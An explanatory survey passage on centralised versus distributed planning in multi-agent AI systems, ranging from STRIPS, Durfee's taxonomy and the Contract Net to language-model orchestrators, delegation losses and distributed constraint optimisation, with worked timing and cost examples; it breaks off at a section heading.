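# Centralised and distributed planning in multi-agent AI systems, and what coordination costs

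## What is divided: planning, execution and the cost of joining them

Multi-agent planning is the study of how several AI agents decide what each will do in a shared task. An agent is a program or robot that observes, decides and acts on its own local information. Examples include delivery robots, aircraft that must keep apart and, more recently, programs in which a large language model chooses each step and calls tools in a loop. Planning and acting can each happen in one place or in many. Using more than one agent also brings a coordination cost, which is everything the agents spend on working together rather than on the task itself.

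### Actions, plans and two robots at one door

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on a single robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planning program, then unfinished, for a robot that moves about and pushes boxes. The program stores the state of the world as a set of statements, such as "the robot is at place a" and "a box is at place b". An action (they wrote "operator") has a name, preconditions and effects. The preconditions are the statements that must be true before the robot can take the action. The effects are two lists, one of statements that become true and one of statements that stop being true. Anything on neither list stays as it was. Without this convention, an earlier system had needed special axioms to establish, after every move of the robot, that the boxes had not moved too.

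A plan is an ordered set of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. In their survey *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017) write the step from state S to the next as S′ = (S \ del) ∪ add, which removes the statements on the delete list and then adds those on the add list.

*Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, Durfee's 1999 textbook chapter, illustrates these terms with two robots, R1 and R2, that make repeated deliveries between two rooms joined by two doors. R1 always travels between the upper locations and R2 between the lower ones, and the same door is closest for both. The preconditions for R1 to pass through that door are that R1 is in the first room and the door is free. The action adds the statement that R1 is in the second room and deletes the statement that R1 is in the first. Each robot's whole plan is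 to pick up its goods, pass through the door and put them down.

Each plan is correct for a robot that has the building to itself, but the two plans can fail together because both robots may reach the door at the same moment. Neither robot's subplan contains this fault. It appears only in the joint plan, which is the combined actions of all the agents, whether or not they are written down in one place.

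The repair only has to order the robots' passages through the door. The two pick-ups can happen in either order or at once, and so can the two put-downs. A partial-order plan fixes the order of two steps only where one depends on the other. If every step takes a minute and the robots take all six steps in turn, the job lasts six minutes, the same as for one robot working alone, ignoring its walk back. With an order only at the door, the job lasts four minutes. Both robots pick up in the first minute. R1 then passes through the door while R2 waits, R2 passes while R1 puts down, and R2 puts down in the last minute. R2 needs a signal that the door is clear. Sending that signal and waiting for it are synchronisation actions, which move no goods and only enforce the order.

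### Who plans and who acts

Nilsson and Fikes distinguished the operator, which the program applies to its description of the world while planning, from the routine, which actually makes the robot move. With one robot the distinction is mostly formal, but with several agents, planning and execution can happen in different machines. Durfee points out that this makes the term "distributed planning" ambiguous, and thinks the vagueness has hampered communication within the field. Either planning or execution can be done by one agent or by several, which gives four combinations.

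| | One agent carries out the plan | Several agents carry out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| One agent plans | Central planning, central execution | Central planning for distributed plans |
| Several agents plan | Distributed planning for centralised plans | Distributed planning for distributed plans |

Durfee leaves out central planning with central execution because it is just traditional planning, but it is still a useful baseline. A single robot that plans and makes both deliveries never meets another robot at the door or sends a message. A team is worth having only if it does better than that robot in some respect.

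In central planning for distributed plans, a dispatcher would work out both routes, add a wait to R2's and send each robot its part. The dispatcher can find the clash before either robot moves, but it has to know where everything is, and the world has to behave as the plan assumes. Language-model teams often work this way, with a central planner called the orchestrator or lead and agents called workers that receive parts of the plan.

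Distributed planning for centralised plans suits problems that need several kinds of expertise, and makes little sense for a case like two robots and a door. In machining a metal part, for example, one planner may reason about the part's shape, another about the cutting operations and another about how to hold it, while they pass a single plan between them.

Durfee calls distributed planning for distributed plans the most challenging version. Each robot plans its own errand, and the two have to discover the problem at the door by themselves. The joint plan may never exist in full anywhere. Durfee requires at a minimum that the agents' plans do not conflict when carried out, and preferably that agents help one another where it is rational to do so. *A New Dynamic Distributed Planning Approach* (2024), written in French, sorts the field by the same two phases but goes further, requiring the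 agents to coordinate their individual plans into one coherent collective plan. Each agent then performs the actions that fit its abilities. Agents should need fewer messages to reach compatible plans than a collective plan, so the choice of definition affects the amount of communication required.

Real systems do not always stay in one cell of the table. *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1989 survey by Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, describes an air-traffic scheme by Cammarata, McArthur and Steeb. Aircraft on a possible collision course choose one of their number to resolve the conflict. That aircraft collects the others' detailed flight plans, changes only its own and sends out the result, so planning is centralised only for the length of one conflict. In simulation, the best choice was usually the aircraft that knew most about the others' plans. In very complex situations,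 though, that aircraft had too much data to handle, and the one with the most room to manoeuvre did better.

### Reasons for distributing

Durfee gives four reasons for spreading the work across agents: parallel work is faster, agents may have different skills, they may have different information, and the plan may require action in several places.

His example for speed is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A blind search for a plan of n steps, with b choices at each step, has on the order of bⁿ sequences to look through. But if the puzzle is split into pieces of k steps, and the solutions are joined in groups of k, level by level, the total work grows only in proportion to n. With an agent for every piece, the time grows with the logarithm of n. For a plan of 64 steps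 and pieces of 4, sixteen agents solve the pieces, four combine the results and one finishes, so 21 units of work take the time of 3. Most of the gain, the fall from b⁶⁴ to 21 units, comes from splitting the puzzle, which a single agent could also do. The additional agents cut the time by a further factor of seven.

Even that factor depends on assumptions. Durfee lists seven for the whole calculation, including that no piece affects the solution of another, that the pieces are of equal size, that there are at least as many agents as pieces, and that splitting the problem, handing out the pieces and collecting the results take negligible time. Few problems satisfy them. Assuming negligible time for these steps amounts to setting coordination cost to zero.

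Differences in skill are a stronger reason to use several agents, because they matter even when the task does not divide cleanly. Designing a car takes specialists in different components and processes. Durfee adds that building one agent that can do everything, even where feasible, is often overkill, since most of its abilities would be idle at any given time. Torreño and colleagues give an example in which no single agent can do the whole job. A factory needs raw materials from another area, and two transport agencies, with one truck each, work in one area only. One truck has to bring the package of materials to a storage facility where the areas meet, the other has to take it to the factory, and the factory has to make the product. They call this a group goal, meaning that every plan that reaches it includes actions by more than one agent. In their companion example, the first agency could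 deliver the package by itself, but handing it over makes a better plan. Such a handover is worthwhile only if it saves more effort than it takes to arrange.

The most important reason the field started was that information was held in separate places. Around 1980, researchers wanted networks of sensors to track vehicles or aircraft over areas too large for any one sensor. In principle, every node could send its raw data to a central site, which would draw the map. Lesser and Corkill, in *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed*, judged that this would take too much communication to be feasible for acoustic vehicle tracking. Their alternative was for each node to form a tentative, possibly wrong interpretation and exchange it with the others.

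The first workshop on distributed AI brought together 22 people in June 1980. Davis (1980), in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*, describes a Carnegie Mellon project to follow a model vehicle with an array of acoustic sensors, early work at SRI International on planning for multiple agents, and the Contract Net, a scheme in which processors announce tasks and bid for them. Davis argued that computing was much cheaper than communicating, so machines should spend most of their time computing. He also thought it might be much easier to coordinate twenty medium-sized machines than to build one machine twenty times as large. Nilsson (1981), in *Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, suggested two more uses, packs of small autonomous submarines and air traffic control. He also gave reliability as a motive, since a loosely coupled system can lose a few members and reorganise the rest. At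 the end of the decade the evidence still came from prototypes and simulations, and a survey by Durfee and colleagues reported that nobody had yet used such a network in a real application.

The last of Durfee's reasons, that actions must happen in separate places, justifies distributing execution but not planning. Handling goods in two places at once takes two robots, but one dispatcher could still do all the planning. Letting the robots change their own plans needs a separate justification, and Durfee argues for it on the grounds that the coordinator may be available only intermittently, the channels to it may be slow, and the agents could replan in parallel.

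### What coordination costs

The costs are of six kinds: computing, messages, waiting, conflict, duplicated work and the spread of errors.

Coordination takes computation because something has to check how the agents' actions fit together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Durfee and colleagues report a judgement by Corkill and Lesser that even in a network of modest size, finding the best activity for every node uses far more resources than the improvement justifies. They conclude that coordination should not use more processing and communication than it saves. Messages take processing as well as transmission, since one agent has to compose each message and another has to interpret it. Sending fewer messages can mean longer waits, because a request and a reply take two trips down the channel, while an unrequested result takes one. But agents that send everything unasked overload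 one another.

The robots' options show how reducing the work of coordination can make execution less efficient, and vice versa. They can assign the doors permanently, so that R2 always takes the long way round. They then need no further coordination, but R2 makes the detour even when R1 is nowhere near. Or they can exchange precise movements, so that R2 sets off at the same time as R1 and stops just short of the door to let it through. This is the most precisely coordinated solution, but according to Durfee it also takes the most effort to find and is the least tolerant of failure, because the robots run closer together.

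Duplicated work is harder to classify because some of it is deliberate, and only unplanned duplication is clearly waste. Durfee and colleagues say the goals of cooperation include both avoiding useless repetition and assigning important tasks to several nodes in case one fails.

The messages that make cooperation possible also spread errors, and evidence from one very small network suggests that a wrong message can do more harm than a missing one. Lesser and Corkill describe pilot experiments with three copies of the speech-understanding program Hearsay-II, each of which received one stretch of a spoken signal and exchanged partial results with the others. The network coped with the loss of up to half its messages, and its performance fell off only gradually. But a copy with noisy data often produced a wrong solution quickly and sent it to copies with better data, which distracted them and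 delayed them considerably.

Later work has divided these costs in other ways. Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects*, compared markets and hierarchies by their production, coordination and vulnerability costs. For language-model teams, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures overhead, message density, redundancy and error amplification separately. Durfee observes that there is usually a minimum subplan size below which division is not worthwhile, and that slower connections between agents raise this minimum.

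Part of the cost of coordination can be counted in advance as the number of channels, or pairs of agents that talk to each other. In a star, where every other agent talks only to one coordinator, n agents need n − 1 channels. If all the agents talk to each other, they need n(n − 1)/2, because each agent has n − 1 partners and each channel is shared by two agents. Five agents need 4 channels in a star and 10 if they all talk to each other, while a hundred agents need 99 and 4,950. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, Brooks applied the second formula to programmers whose parts must each be coordinated with every other part, and warned that the effort of communicating may cancel the whole gain from dividing the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) applies the comparison to language models, where a single coordinator keeps the number of channels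 proportional to the number of agents.

In a star of a hundred agents, the coordinator still has 99 partners, as many as each member of an all-to-all team, while every other agent has one. Durfee and colleagues object to a single coordinator partly because it is a bottleneck that information from the network could overwhelm. A team without a coordinator does not have to use all 4,950 channels. Sensor nodes that watch neighbouring areas, for example, need to exchange messages when a vehicle comes near their common boundary, but they do not need to involve the rest of the network.

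The number of channels also does not determine the number of messages. If each of the four workers in a five-agent star exchanges 20 messages with the coordinator, the star carries 80 messages. If five agents in all-to-all contact each send one message to every other agent, they exchange 20. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* measured slightly more overhead in its centralised language-model teams than in its decentralised ones.

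## One planner, many executors

A central planner sees the whole plan before any worker acts, so it can choose where to divide it. Durfee gives a procedure in five steps:

1. Make a partial-order plan that reaches the goal, preferring plans with few ordering constraints between steps.
2. Cut the plan into subplans so that most constraints fall inside a subplan and few run from one subplan to another.
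3. Where a constraint does run between subplans, insert synchronisation actions.
4. Allot the subplans to agents. If this fails, go back and cut the plan differently, or make another plan. If it succeeds, fill in the remaining details, such as which agent each signal goes to.
5. Start the agents and, optionally, monitor their progress.

The planner cannot always take these steps in order. It is hard to find out which agents are free for a subplan before working out what the subplan contains, so the plan that divides best may include subplans that no agent is free to take on. Durfee suggests that when communication channels are slow or unreliable, it may be better not to distribute the plan at all. How much delay is acceptable depends on how the plan is divided.

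### Where to cut the plan

Suppose a task consists of six ten-minute jobs, A to F. A must be finished before B and C start, and B, C, D and E must all be finished before F, which might be assembling the parts made in the other jobs. One agent alone needs 60 minutes. With two workers, a signal takes m minutes to arrive, and the sender can keep working in the meantime.

Split 1 divides the jobs evenly. The first worker does A, B and F, and the second does D, E and C, in that order. Four of the six ordering constraints run between the workers, but two signals are enough to enforce them, one from the first worker after A and one from the second worker after C. If m is 10 or less, the signal about A arrives by minute 20, when the second worker finishes E, so it delays nobody. C ends at minute 30, the signal about it arrives at 30 + m, and F ends at 40 + m. If m is more than 10, the second worker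 has to wait for the signal about A. It starts C at 10 + m and ends it at 20 + m, its own signal arrives at 20 + 2m, and F ends at 30 + 2m. At m = 15 the team takes 60 minutes, the same as a single agent, and with slower signals it takes longer.

Split 2 gives A, B, C and F to the first worker and only D and E to the second. Two constraints link the workers' tasks, and one signal after E covers both. The first worker is ready for F at minute 30. The signal arrives at minute 20 + m, so for m up to 10 it arrives in time and the job takes 40 minutes. For larger m, the job takes 30 + m minutes, and from m = 30 the split is no faster than one worker doing everything.

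| Signal time m | One agent | Split 1 | Split 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 15 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| 20 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

The splits differ only in who does C. C uses a result from the first worker and produces one that the first worker needs, so assigning it to another worker adds a round trip. Split 1 divides the work more evenly, but it is slower whenever signals take any time. A third worker would not help much. If one worker does A, B and F, another does D and C, and the third does E, the job takes 30 + 2m minutes. This is faster than Split 2 only when m is less than 5, and it requires three signals and an extra agent.

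So far we have counted only the time a signal spends in transit, but handing over work also takes effort. Suppose the first worker is also the planner and needs 12 minutes to explain a subplan. Giving away E alone would save it 10 minutes of work, so the job would take 62 minutes. Giving away D and E together would save 20 minutes for the same 12-minute explanation, and the job would take 52 minutes as long as m is no more than 10. The smallest subplan worth handing over is therefore one that saves the planner more time than the handover takes, and whose result can come back before the planner runs out of other things to do.

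The fifth step doesn't specify who sends the signals. If signals go through the planner, each makes two trips instead of one, and Split 2 stops being worthwhile at m = 15 instead of 30. *Distributed Method Selection and Dispatching of Contingent, Temporally Flexible Plans* (Block, 2007) describes a system called Kirk that had this problem. Kirk handled plans whose steps had a range of possible durations, so it had to decide at run time when each step would start. One master agent made all these decisions and told every other agent when to act, which created a bottleneck in messages and computation.

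Block's own version distributes the plan among the agents, which signal one another directly. With A agents, it cuts the peak message load by a factor on the order of A/e′, where e′ is the number of timing links per step in the prepared plan. The saving is largest when there are many agents and each step has few timing links. The average computation per agent falls roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Tests on generated plans confirmed both results, and Block also used the system to control two robot arms in an assembly task. The agents still carry out one joint plan, but no single agent has to direct them during execution.

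### Finding a worker for each subplan

In the six-job example it does not matter which worker gets which subplan. When agents differ in skill, position or workload, the planner has to find out who is suitable and available. A standard method is the Contract Net protocol, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, specified and tried out in simulation. An agent with a task to give away acts as its manager, and an agent that takes it on becomes a contractor. The protocol has four main messages:

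- The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
- Agents that are free and meet the conditions compare the announcements they have received and send a bid on the one that suits them best.
- The manager compares the bids and awards the task. It may do so before the deadline if a satisfactory bid comes in.
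- The contractor does the work and reports the result.

Smith's example is setting up a sensor network. The managers have computing power but no sensors, so they need sensor nodes to send them data. A manager selects contractors that cover its whole area with a good mix of sensor types, while a sensor node chooses the nearest manager, because communication is easier over a short distance. Each side applies its own criteria, and a contract needs the agreement of both. Roles are also temporary. A contractor can split its task and act as manager for the pieces, so control forms a hierarchy in which no agent is permanently in charge.

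If a manager auctions a task to n candidates and all of them bid, the auction takes n announcements, n bids, one award and one report, or 2n + 2 messages. With ten candidates that is 22. If the manager already knows which agent it wants, it can offer the task directly, which takes 3 messages for the offer, acceptance and report. Each refusal adds two messages, so even if nine agents refuse and the tenth accepts, the total is only 21. The advantage of an auction is therefore speed and choice, because the manager asks all ten agents at once and can pick the best bid. A manager that makes offers one at a time may need ten round trips, and it has to take the first agent that accepts.

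Smith reduced message traffic by including conditions in the announcement that stop unsuitable agents from bidding, allowing only idle agents to bid, and not having the manager notify the losers. Without notification, an agent may have several bids outstanding. Since bids are binding, it may win more than one task, and the tasks then wait in a queue while other agents are idle. Under a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), agents that do not want the task must refuse explicitly, and every losing bidder receives a rejection. If all n candidates bid and one wins, this takes up to 3n + 1 messages, or 31 with ten candidates. In return, the manager knows which agents have declined, and bidders know whether they have won. Once the manager accepts a proposal, the contractor is committed to the task, so other agents can base their plans on that commitment.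 The contractor must also report failure as well as success.

Sometimes no agent bids on a task. Smith gives three possible reasons: every suitable agent is busy, an idle agent prefers other tasks, or no agent can do the work. The manager can't tell which reason applies from the lack of bids, so it can ask agents to reply immediately with "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". If the agents are busy or prefer other tasks, the manager announces the task again later. If they are ineligible, it may relax the eligibility conditions. The manager can also do the task itself once it is free.

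Durfee adds that the timing of repeated announcements matters, because long gaps leave agents idle and short ones clog the network. In a heavily loaded network, it is better to reverse the procedure, so that idle agents announce that they are free and managers answer with tasks. The manager can also return from step 4 to step 2 and divide the problem differently to suit the available agents. Durfee thought that researchers had paid too little attention to this option.

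Running an auction adds to the work of handing over a subplan, so a subplan must be larger to be worth handing over. Smith likewise argues that contracting suits fairly large tasks that need little synchronisation. It works less well when the links between tasks only appear during the work. In Durfee's example of vehicle tracking, contracts can assign sensors to areas, but they cannot settle in advance which sensors will need one another's results, because that depends on where the vehicles go.

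### Orchestrators and subagents

Language-model teams use the same arrangement. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, describes the version that the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support. The orchestrator starts subagents, which are workers with their own instructions and a restricted set of tools, and may start another wave once it has their results. It does not need an auction because it creates its workers on demand.

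The main reason for this design is that a language model's context is limited. The context is the text the model works from when it decides what to do next, including instructions, earlier messages and everything that tools have returned. It has a maximum length, and the quality of the model's answers can fall well before it is full. A subagent can read fifty web pages in its own context and return one paragraph, so the full text of those pages never reaches the orchestrator.

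Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes one such team in detail. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes, and by which its use is charged). It then starts several subagents, each to search the web on one aspect of the question. The lead combines their findings and decides whether to send out more. When it has enough, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

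On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. This task is close to an ideal case for central planning, because the searches don't depend on one another.

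The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. A single agent typically used about 4 times as many as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to this. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 90.2% comes from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens, which is why comparisons at equal token budgets matter later on. In Anthropic's defence, a single agent cannot simply use four times as many tokens, because it would run into the limits of its context. This defence is weaker for tasks that fit in one context.

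Whether multiple agents save time depends on what they are compared with. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running three to five subagents at once and letting each use several tools in parallel, where an earlier version of its system had done these things in sequence. But according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same task, and often take longer because they do so much more computing. The company now gives thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel agents.

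Some of the lost time came from waiting. In the 2025 system, the lead started a group of subagents and did nothing until all of them had returned, so one slow search could hold up everything. Waiting for the whole group imposes more order than the task requires. If the six jobs from the earlier example run in waves, A, D and E form the first wave, B and C the second, and F the third. If signals take no time and there are enough workers, the whole job takes 30 minutes. If E takes 30 minutes instead of 10, B and C wait for it even though they depend only on A, and the whole job takes 50 minutes. Workers that followed the partial order would start B and C at minute 10 and finish the job at minute 40. While waiting, the lead also could not redirect a subagent that had gone off course.

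The lead can also keep working while its subagents run. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how Claude Code starts subagents in the background and receives their results as they come in, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists this as the default, with a normal limit of twenty subagents at a time. This takes more coordination. Anthropic had put off the change in 2025 because results arriving at different times are harder to combine, agents may work from different versions of the facts, and errors can spread among them. Slow workers can also delay peer-to-peer coding teams, even though no lead is waiting for them.

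The lead also has to judge how much to delegate. Early versions of the research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic wrote rules of thumb into the lead's instructions: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. These rules serve the same purpose as a minimum subplan size, but the designers set them by trial and error instead of calculating them.

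### What gets lost between planner and worker

In the classical procedure, a subplan lists steps with explicit preconditions and effects. An orchestrator instead writes its workers a description of the task, based on a conversation and many documents that they will never see. The workers will lack any information the description leaves out unless they can find it themselves.

Subagents in Anthropic's research system duplicated work when the lead agent's instructions were too short. Told only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. The lead now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* has a similar list and adds that the subagent should know when to stop and report that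 it is unsure.

An orchestrator's instructions can be detailed and still omit something the subagent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents, using an orchestrator that passes the coding to a subagent. In one case the orchestrator had the name of the data field that held a contract for review but did not pass it on. The subagent's code tried three other names, so the finished program never read the contract. Such omissions affected 29 of 292 builds (about 10%), mostly in compliance tasks, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. This gap probably overstates how much complete instructions would have helped, because the benchmark looked for omissions where a build had gone wrong. The count of 29 is a lower bound, because it excludes details that the orchestrator passed on only after the subagent had written the code.

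The orchestrator can also add false information. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2025 for simple facts: the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, GDP growth rates and the launch years of products. Half of the test conditions covered facts from before the models' training ended, and half covered later facts. In the single-agent version, the agent could search the web. In the delegated versions, the orchestrator had no web access and relied on workers that ran on the same model, started with a fresh context and returned only their final answers.

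Over the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, an orchestrator that had to delegate every question did worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and the same in one. An orchestrator that could choose whether to delegate did worse in 22. On older facts, the single agent and the orchestrator that had to delegate both averaged about 0.77. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 0.75 and that orchestrator 0.66.

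The newer facts were harder to delegate because the orchestrator filled in details from memory. When asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its worker to look up a song of the same name, and the worker correctly gave the song's year, 2015. GPT-5 often added a guess about what kind of work a title referred to. For books from 2026, it was right only 4 to 6% of the time when it delegated, against 63% when it wrote its own searches. An agent that searches for itself can see from the results that it guessed wrong, but a worker has only the instruction and may follow it even against the evidence. One worker came across the right book three times while looking for a film that its orchestrator had invented.

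Information is also lost when workers report back to the orchestrator. When a web page refused access, single agents got about 73% of the affected questions right, while the two delegated versions got 54% and 52%. A single agent has a record of which page failed and can try another. An orchestrator may have no record of the failure and send a new worker to the same page. Orchestrators also repeated successful work, sending out the same task again after 8.8% of correct answers on the newer facts.

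Better instructions helped only a little. When Stojanovska and colleagues told the workers to report pages they could not open, GPT-5's score on recent GDP figures rose from 0.35 to 0.44 under compulsory delegation, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. The score of the smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 0.73 to 0.64. An instruction never to add assumptions would also have a drawback, because correct additions help. In one case the orchestrator named the author of a book, which led the worker to the right book.

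The experiment gave delegation little chance to help. Each request contained at most five short, independent questions, so a single agent's context had little time to fill up. Some test sets were also small, and the Qwen model did better with compulsory delegation in six of its eight conditions. The results are good evidence that the handover itself causes errors, even when the tasks do not depend on each other, but weaker evidence about long research tasks like Anthropic's.

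*AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of giving workers context, using 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Workers that received only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps, and workers that received the orchestrator's whole context had to deal with a lot of irrelevant material. Workers did best when the orchestrator picked out the relevant parts of the history for them. The sample is small, but the result fits the purpose of subagents, since copying the whole context to every worker would bring back the problem they are meant to solve. Claude Code offers both extremes, with ordinary subagents that start fresh and "forks" that inherit everything.

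*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that translate mathematics into a language a computer can check. The orchestrator can select notes to attach to a task, such as a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples, or an earlier agent's memo about useful existing results. The next worker then does not have to repeat the search or try to prove something false.

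In a long task, an orchestrator may write each brief from an earlier brief instead of from the original material, losing details at every step. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), most of the loss came from writing each note from the one before it. When the two strongest models wrote their notes from the full record, still within 300 characters, they recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where it was largest. A system can keep the record outside the context, where whoever writes the next brief can consult it. This takes storage but no extra context.

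Dividing the task in a better place also reduces the loss. Anthropic advises against dividing software work by role, with separate agents to plan, write code, test and review. In one experiment with such a team, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The company recommends giving a feature and its tests to the same agent, because writing the tests requires everything the agent learned while building the feature. The six-job example keeps C with A and B for the same reason. A separate agent works better for running a finished program against a fixed set of tests, since it only needs to know what the program should do.

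Even an orchestrator that divides a task well cannot anticipate every link between subplans. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which one subagent checks security and another checks the overall design. If the first finds a flaw in how users log in, the second may need to know about it, but the two cannot talk to each other. The orchestrator has to notice that the finding matters to the second subagent and pass it on, and important details are often lost after several such handovers.

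## Many planners building one plan

Some plans need more kinds of knowledge than one planner can use efficiently. Durfee gives the example of a system for planning how to machine a metal part, built by Kambhampati, Cutkosky and colleagues (1991). The plan has to set the order of the cuts, the tool for each cut and how a vise or clamps hold the part. In principle, one planner could do all this with actions that have preconditions and effects. But geometry and clamping forces are hard to express in that format, and planning becomes prohibitively slow as the descriptions grow more detailed. The researchers therefore kept a general planner and added two specialist programs to work with it.

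### Passing one draft along

One example is machining a pillow block, a support for a shaft, with several slots and holes. The geometry specialist goes first and checks whether a tool can reach each feature. The drill's path to hole 4 runs through the space that slot 1 will occupy. Cutting slot 1 removes all the metal in the way, so the specialist records that slot 1 must come before hole 4. The general planner starts from this ordering and adds operations and tools. Hole 4, for instance, needs centre-drilling and then drilling.

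The fixturing specialist goes last. It groups the steps that need the part in the same position, so that the machinist has to clamp it as few times as possible, and calculates whether the clamps can hold it. The part changes shape with every cut, so the specialist can't check a partial-order plan and has to choose one complete order for the groups.

If the clamps cannot hold the part for some group of steps, the specialist first splits the group, which adds a clamping but leaves the planner's work intact. If the problem is a single step, the specialist can reorder the groups so that the part has a different shape at that step, or it can have the tool approach from another side. Changing the tool's direction sends the draft back, because the geometry specialist may find new obstructions and the planner may have to reorder the cuts. The program still tries a new direction first, since repairing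 the machining plan usually takes less time than repeating the clamping analysis.

Design changes follow the same route. When the designer moves hole 4 from the side of the block to the top, the hole no longer has to be made after slot 1. The planner removes that ordering constraint and keeps most of its plan, and the fixturing specialist splits one group in two and reuses much of its earlier analysis.

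The system's planner receives orderings from the specialists without the reasons for them or the cost of breaking them. It therefore treats them all as fixed and may be unable to repair a plan without starting again. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed labelling each constraint as a strict requirement or a preference, with a cost for violating it.

They also listed the strict sequence as a limitation. If three planners each need ten minutes, a draft takes thirty minutes to pass through all of them, and two are idle at any moment.

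### Working in parallel and reconciling

The planners can instead start at the same time, each on its own part, and then compare results. Durfee's example is a communication network in which each agent manages one area. The agents tentatively assign network connections to circuits, tell their neighbours what they chose, and try other assignments wherever two of them disagree, until all the assignments are compatible.

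Suppose two areas are joined by an upper and a lower link, each with room for one circuit, and circuits a and b both have to cross. The western agent puts a on the upper link and b on the lower, while the eastern agent does the reverse. Each plan works within its own area, but the circuits do not connect at the border. Either agent can fix this by swapping its two circuits, but if both swap at once, the plans still conflict.

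Working in parallel saves time when the planners' first guesses usually fit together or are easy to change. It would not have helped the fixturing specialist much, because that agent needed the machining plan to know what shape to hold. Settling the hardest disputes first also helps, because otherwise agents might settle many easy matters and then have to undo them. In one method that Durfee describes, agents that need the same machines or time slots announce their likely demands. Each resource adds up the demands for it and sends the agents the total, and the agents then try to reserve the most contested slots first.

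Reconciling the agents' partial plans is a constraint problem spread over several agents. Each agent has choices to make, some combinations of choices are unacceptable, and no agent knows all the constraints. In design work, agents can also relax a requirement when nothing else works. To decide which one, they need to know how serious each violation would be.

### Distributed constraint optimisation

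The standard formal version is the distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, define it by five components:

- a set of agents;
- a set of variables, each of which stands for one decision;
- a domain for each variable, which is the finite list of values it can take;
- a set of cost functions, each of which gives a cost for every combination of values of the few variables it covers, or marks the combination as forbidden;
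- a rule that gives each variable to one agent, which alone sets its value.

The agents look for the assignment of values that minimises the sum of all the cost functions. In the usual version, an agent knows only the cost functions that involve its own variables and exchanges messages only with its neighbours, the agents that share a cost function with it. The problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with its size.

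For example, suppose three robots must each use either a north door (N) or a south door (S). Robots 1 and 2 arrive at about the same time, as do robots 2 and 3, but robots 1 and 3 never meet. If two robots that meet choose the same door, they get in each other's way, which adds a penalty of 3. The south door is a detour, with a penalty of 2 each for robots 1 and 2, and 1 for robot 3. The north door has no penalty of its own, so a robot that ignores the others chooses it. If all three do so, there are two clashes and the total penalty is 6.

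Sharing their choices is not enough to solve this. If all three start at N and each then switches to whatever is best given its neighbours' choices, they all move to S, where the total is 11. In the next round they all move back to N, and the cycle can repeat forever.

The agents can find the best plan by passing cost tables along the chain. Agent 3 works out its lowest cost for each choice agent 2 might make. If agent 2 chooses N, agent 3's best option is the detour, which has a cost of 1. If agent 2 chooses S, agent 3's best option is N, which has a cost of 0. Agent 3 then sends agent 2 the table (N:1, S:0).

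Agent 2 does the same for agent 1, and includes agent 3's costs. Each sum below adds the cost of a clash with agent 1, the cost of agent 2's detour, and the entry from agent 3's table.

| Agent 1's choice | Cost if agent 2 picks N | Cost if agent 2 picks S | Agent 2 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| S | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 1 |

Agent 2 sends agent 1 the table (N:2, S:1). Agent 1 adds its own costs, which gives 2 for N and 2 + 1 = 3 for S, and picks N. It tells agent 2, which looks up its best reply, S, and tells agent 3, which picks N. The result is N, S, N at a total cost of 2. This takes four messages, two tables up the chain and two choices down. Agent 1's choice takes agent 3's costs into account, even though agent 1 never learns that agent 3 exists.

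### Two exact algorithms

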